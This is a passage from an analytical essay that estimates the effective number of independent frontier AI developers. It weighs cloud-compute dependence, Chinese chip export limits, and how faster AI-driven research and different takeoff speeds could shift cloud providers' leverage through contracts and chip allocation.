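Chinese cloud companies have made similar deals with developers. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800m for roughly 36% of Moonshot. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba paid partly in cloud credits, which makes this a compute-for-equity deal like the early American ones. Alibaba also invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. Tencent, which has its own cloud business and models, has backed all three companies. Later funding rounds have probably reduced Alibaba's percentage stake in Moonshot, and Zhipu and MiniMax have since gone public in Hong Kong.

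Alibaba therefore invests in, supplies and competes with Moonshot, much as Google does with Anthropic. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and was ahead of every other Chinese developer in March in the preference ranking that Stanford HAI cites. Moonshot has since become the strongest Chinese developer on Artificial Analysis's index. In October, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, but was far behind on science.

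Some Chinese developers do not need an investor's cloud. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have their own data centres. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research before US export controls tightened. This meant DeepSeek could start without giving a cloud company a share of the business.

There are no comparable estimates of how much compute each Chinese developer uses, so a count has to give them equal weight. The effective number of developers among Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would be 4 if all were independent. It would be 3.2 if Moonshot depended completely on Alibaba but Alibaba did not depend on Moonshot, and 2.7 if Z.ai also depended completely on Alibaba. Moonshot and Z.ai are probably less dependent than this, because Tencent is also an investor in both and a possible supplier. Chinese developers also release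 many of their models as open weights, which other companies can run without Alibaba's agreement, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro in late October.

A shortage of chips may limit Chinese developers more than Alibaba does. Epoch AI notes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, but that they can also rent computing power abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips they could not buy at home.

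That route has become harder. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. At the frontier's recent pace, an extra six months would put Moonshot about seven points further behind on Epoch AI's index.

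Moonshot would probably fail the withdrawal test if it counted the US government as a supplier. Anthropic and Moonshot each rely on a cloud company that competes with them, but Anthropic can look for replacement chips almost anywhere, while Moonshot's best alternatives to Alibaba may need the US government's permission.

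## Would the count hold if AI progress became much faster?

Three developers count as independent if each is allowed a year to recover from losing a supplier. That allowance is generous if AI progress speeds up, because a developer that spent the year short of chips could fall behind its rivals by several years of progress at the 2024 pace, even if nobody had broken a contract.

### Takeoff speed and polarity

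Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. One measure is how long a year's worth of earlier progress now takes. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a threefold acceleration as a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace every four months.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor gets so far ahead that no other can check it, and multipolar if several still can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the speed of takeoff affects which outcome is more likely. If takeoff lasts years, several projects can go through it at about the same time, but if it lasts days or weeks, the first may finish before the second starts.

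Suppose developer B is always six months behind developer A. At the old pace, A's lead is six months of progress. If A's research becomes ten times as fast, A makes what would have been five years of progress before B reaches the point where A's speed-up began. B may then speed up in the same way, but A will have had six months to use a very large lead.

B could close some of the gap by using A's models in its own research, if A sells them, but developers do not sell all their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Public rankings omit these models, so a count based on those rankings could miss an existing lead.

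### Why faster research makes chips more valuable

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, research moves about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). The progress gained from one extra chip also rises by about the same factor, because each chip is now used to test ideas from a much more productive team.

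A cloud provider with its own AI laboratory would collect the same rent under an existing contract, while the chips it rents out would become 3.5 times as useful to its own researchers. It could earn more by moving those chips to its own laboratory, especially if being first is very valuable.

Losing chips also becomes more damaging as AI does more of the work, because AI labour runs on chips too. In this model, a developer that loses half its research compute slows down by 27% if its labour is unaffected. If AI did all the work and its output fell in proportion to compute, the slowdown would be 50%.

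In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic may already have roughly a tenfold increase in labour. She reasons that if overall progress is twice as fast while training compute has grown at its old rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to account for the easy ideas running out. Her figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

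At least one chip owner planned for this. Elon Musk kept SpaceX's contract with Anthropic short because "I thought we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

### Do algorithms or chips drive progress?

The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

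The doubling is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. That analysis matters here because a shortage of chips for experiments is the bottleneck that would give cloud providers the most power.

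OpenAI, like Anthropic, is probably speeding up. It has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the result may not apply to other subjects.

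The clearest evidence for the role of algorithms comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models used less than five times as much compute. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

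A run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with the compute these companies rent. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, roughly 29,000 H100s could finish the run in 100 days. All the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could finish it in two and a half days. A cloud provider would therefore struggle to stop a run of this size by refusing to host it, because many smaller companies could host it instead.

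But finding the algorithms takes far more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Kaplan himself says compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish says compute remains an important foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

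Tadepalli goes further, arguing that when AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because he is describing compute for experiments. His figure depends on Anthropic's incentives, but the company's accounts also support his argument. About four-fifths of its computing bill in early 2026 was for research and future models.

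If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that research needs, cloud providers lose leverage and more developers can reach the frontier. But the providers' leverage grows if each new algorithm takes more experiments to find. The evidence suggests that providers have weak leverage over a single training run and much stronger leverage over a year of research.

Some algorithms may also bring larger gains to developers with more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A small developer that learned about such a method would gain little from it. Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks this effect only slightly weakens the case that software alone could produce an intelligence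 explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

### Months of research against years of contracts

The table converts calendar time into progress at METR's baseline pace, which is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic is twice that pace, and the tenfold pace is only an illustration.

| Event | Calendar time | Progress at twice the earlier pace | Progress at ten times |
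|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's notice to Anthropic | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, up to the August ruling | About 5 months | 10 months | About 4 years |
| A new data centre, such as TeraWulf's in Kentucky | 1–2 years | 2–4 years | 10–20 years |
| Musk's case against OpenAI, up to the verdict | About 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| Time left on Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds | 6.5–9.3 years | 13–19 years | 65–93 years |

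Even at today's pace of AI progress, Anthropic could not replace SpaceX's chips with a new data centre in 90 days. A court might order a supplier to keep delivering while a case continued, but if the court refused, the developer would receive any damages long after the chips would have been useful.

The withdrawal test would also need a shorter limit, because if progress doubled in speed, six months would matter as much as a year did before. If the remaining suppliers' capacity grows fourfold a year, Anthropic would recover from losing SpaceX in about six months and only just pass a six-month limit. OpenAI would need about eight months to recover from losing Microsoft, so it would fail the test. If capacity only doubles each year, both would fail, leaving only Google in the count.

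OpenAI and Anthropic could protect some of their research by serving fewer customers. If OpenAI lost the 60% of its compute that Microsoft may supply and used all the rest for research, it would still have 80% of its former research compute, assuming it had been splitting compute evenly between research and customers, as in 2025. Anthropic spends a larger share on research, so after losing half its compute it could keep only about 62% of its former research compute. Either company could survive like this for a while, but it would have hardly any revenue, and a rival might now have the chips it had lost.

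### A cloud provider keeps new capacity for itself

Google could most easily do this, because it owns its chips and has a leading model.

1. Gemini starts to speed up Google's own research, so extra TPUs become more valuable inside the company.
2. Google keeps running the chips that Anthropic already rents, but uses new data centres for Gemini and declines to sell Anthropic more.
3. Anthropic's research compute stops growing while Google's doubles. In Tadepalli's model, Google's research becomes 1.4 times as fast if only its experiments benefit, and twice as fast if AI does all its research work.
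4. Gemini improves faster, which makes the next batch of chips more valuable to Google as well.

Google could withhold new capacity from Anthropic without breaching a contract, unless it had promised that capacity. If it had, Anthropic's remedies would save Anthropic money but would not provide any chips. The TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom are better protection, since Google cannot simply switch them off.

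Google would also give up rent and might reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. This is a strong deterrent in ordinary times, but a weaker one if Google's managers believe the first company to automate its research will earn far more than those shares are worth.

SpaceX could go further and take back chips that Anthropic already uses, and it could have all of them back by the end of May 2027. Microsoft has less reason to try this with OpenAI, because its licence already covers OpenAI's models after AGI and OpenAI is one of its largest customers.

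### A cloud provider backs a developer it partly owns

Amazon supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI but owns much more of Anthropic. If Claude pulled ahead of OpenAI's models, Amazon could give Anthropic first choice of new Trainium chips. Anthropic's research would speed up, its shares would rise in value, and Amazon would have more reason to favour it. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but Amazon wouldn't need votes to do this because it decides who gets its chips.

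OpenAI's existing contract with Amazon should protect the capacity it has reserved, though the public terms don't show how quickly Amazon must deliver it. OpenAI's other suppliers, especially Microsoft, protect it better. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft favours OpenAI over Anthropic, because it owns far more of OpenAI.

If each cloud provider favoured one developer, Amazon would support Anthropic, Microsoft OpenAI, and Google its own Gemini. There would still be three leaders, but Anthropic and OpenAI would each depend more on one supplier than they do now, which would lower the effective number of independent developers. A new developer without a large backer would have the most trouble getting chips.

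### One developer outbids the others

A developer with the best model can charge more for it and spend the money on chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel.

So far, no developer's compute spending has outgrown its rivals' fast enough to leave only one developer. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies started with equal spending and these trends continued, Anthropic would be spending 1.8 times as much as OpenAI after two years. The effective number of developers for the pair would fall only from 2 to about 1.85.

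A fast takeoff could widen the gap between the leading developer and its rivals much faster, but the leader would need to find companies willing to sell it computing capacity. Most large data centres already have tenants on long contracts, and Google is unlikely to sell the chips it needs for Gemini. The leader could outbid others for new capacity and for contracts with short notice periods. It might also have to raise the money for this from investors, since a model can improve faster than customers start paying for it.

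| Contract term | If a cloud keeps new chips | If a cloud favours another developer | If a rival bids more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reservation of running chips | Protects those chips only | Protects those chips only | Protects them until it ends |
| Minimum spending commitment | Binds the customer, so little help | Little help | Little help without a reservation |
| Right to leave after a serious breach | Saves money but supplies no chips | Saves money but supplies no chips | Helps only if the supplier breaks the contract |
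| 90-day exit | Lets the supplier take chips back | Lets it move them to its favourite | Lets it accept the higher bid |
| Non-voting shares | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Chips leased from another company | Strong protection | Strong protection | Protection until the lease ends |

A long contract can therefore protect a developer if AI progress accelerates but burden it if demand for AI falls. None of these terms guarantees the developer its share of future growth, which may be what it needs most.

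### Does takeoff speed or chip ownership decide the outcome?

Cotra's argument depends mostly on speed. If better AI makes research faster and that research makes better AI, a simple extrapolation of METR's result reaches superintelligence within a year. Few new data centres would open in that time, so the developer that automated its research first could win with the chips it already had. Its cloud provider might not learn how far ahead the developer was until it was too late.

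That extrapolation assumes nothing slows the process down, and specialists disagree about this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, found that some observers expected automated research to rapidly accelerate progress, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Other writers on takeoff give compute a larger role. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes research as depending on how many tasks AI can do and on compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that AI companies move most of their compute out of research that makes models more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

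If so, control over chips could matter a lot even in a fast takeoff. But the proposal is for AI companies in general, whereas a cloud provider that cut off one developer would delay only that developer and might speed up another by giving it the chips.

The number of projects also matters to people who worry about concentrated power. In a 2024 essay, Forethought argued against merging Western AGI development into a single project, largely because it would concentrate too much power. A chip shortage that left one developer ahead could have a similar effect, even without a merger.

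Ownership probably matters most if takeoff lasts from several months to a few years. Suppliers could then end short contracts and redirect new chips before developers could build replacements. Over a longer period, Anthropic and OpenAI could find other suppliers, as they have already done.

If a takeoff lasted only weeks, notice periods would protect tenants as long as owners respected them. But an owner could break its contract and cut off the power or network, and a court might act too late to help. Of the three leaders, only Google does not face this risk from a landlord.
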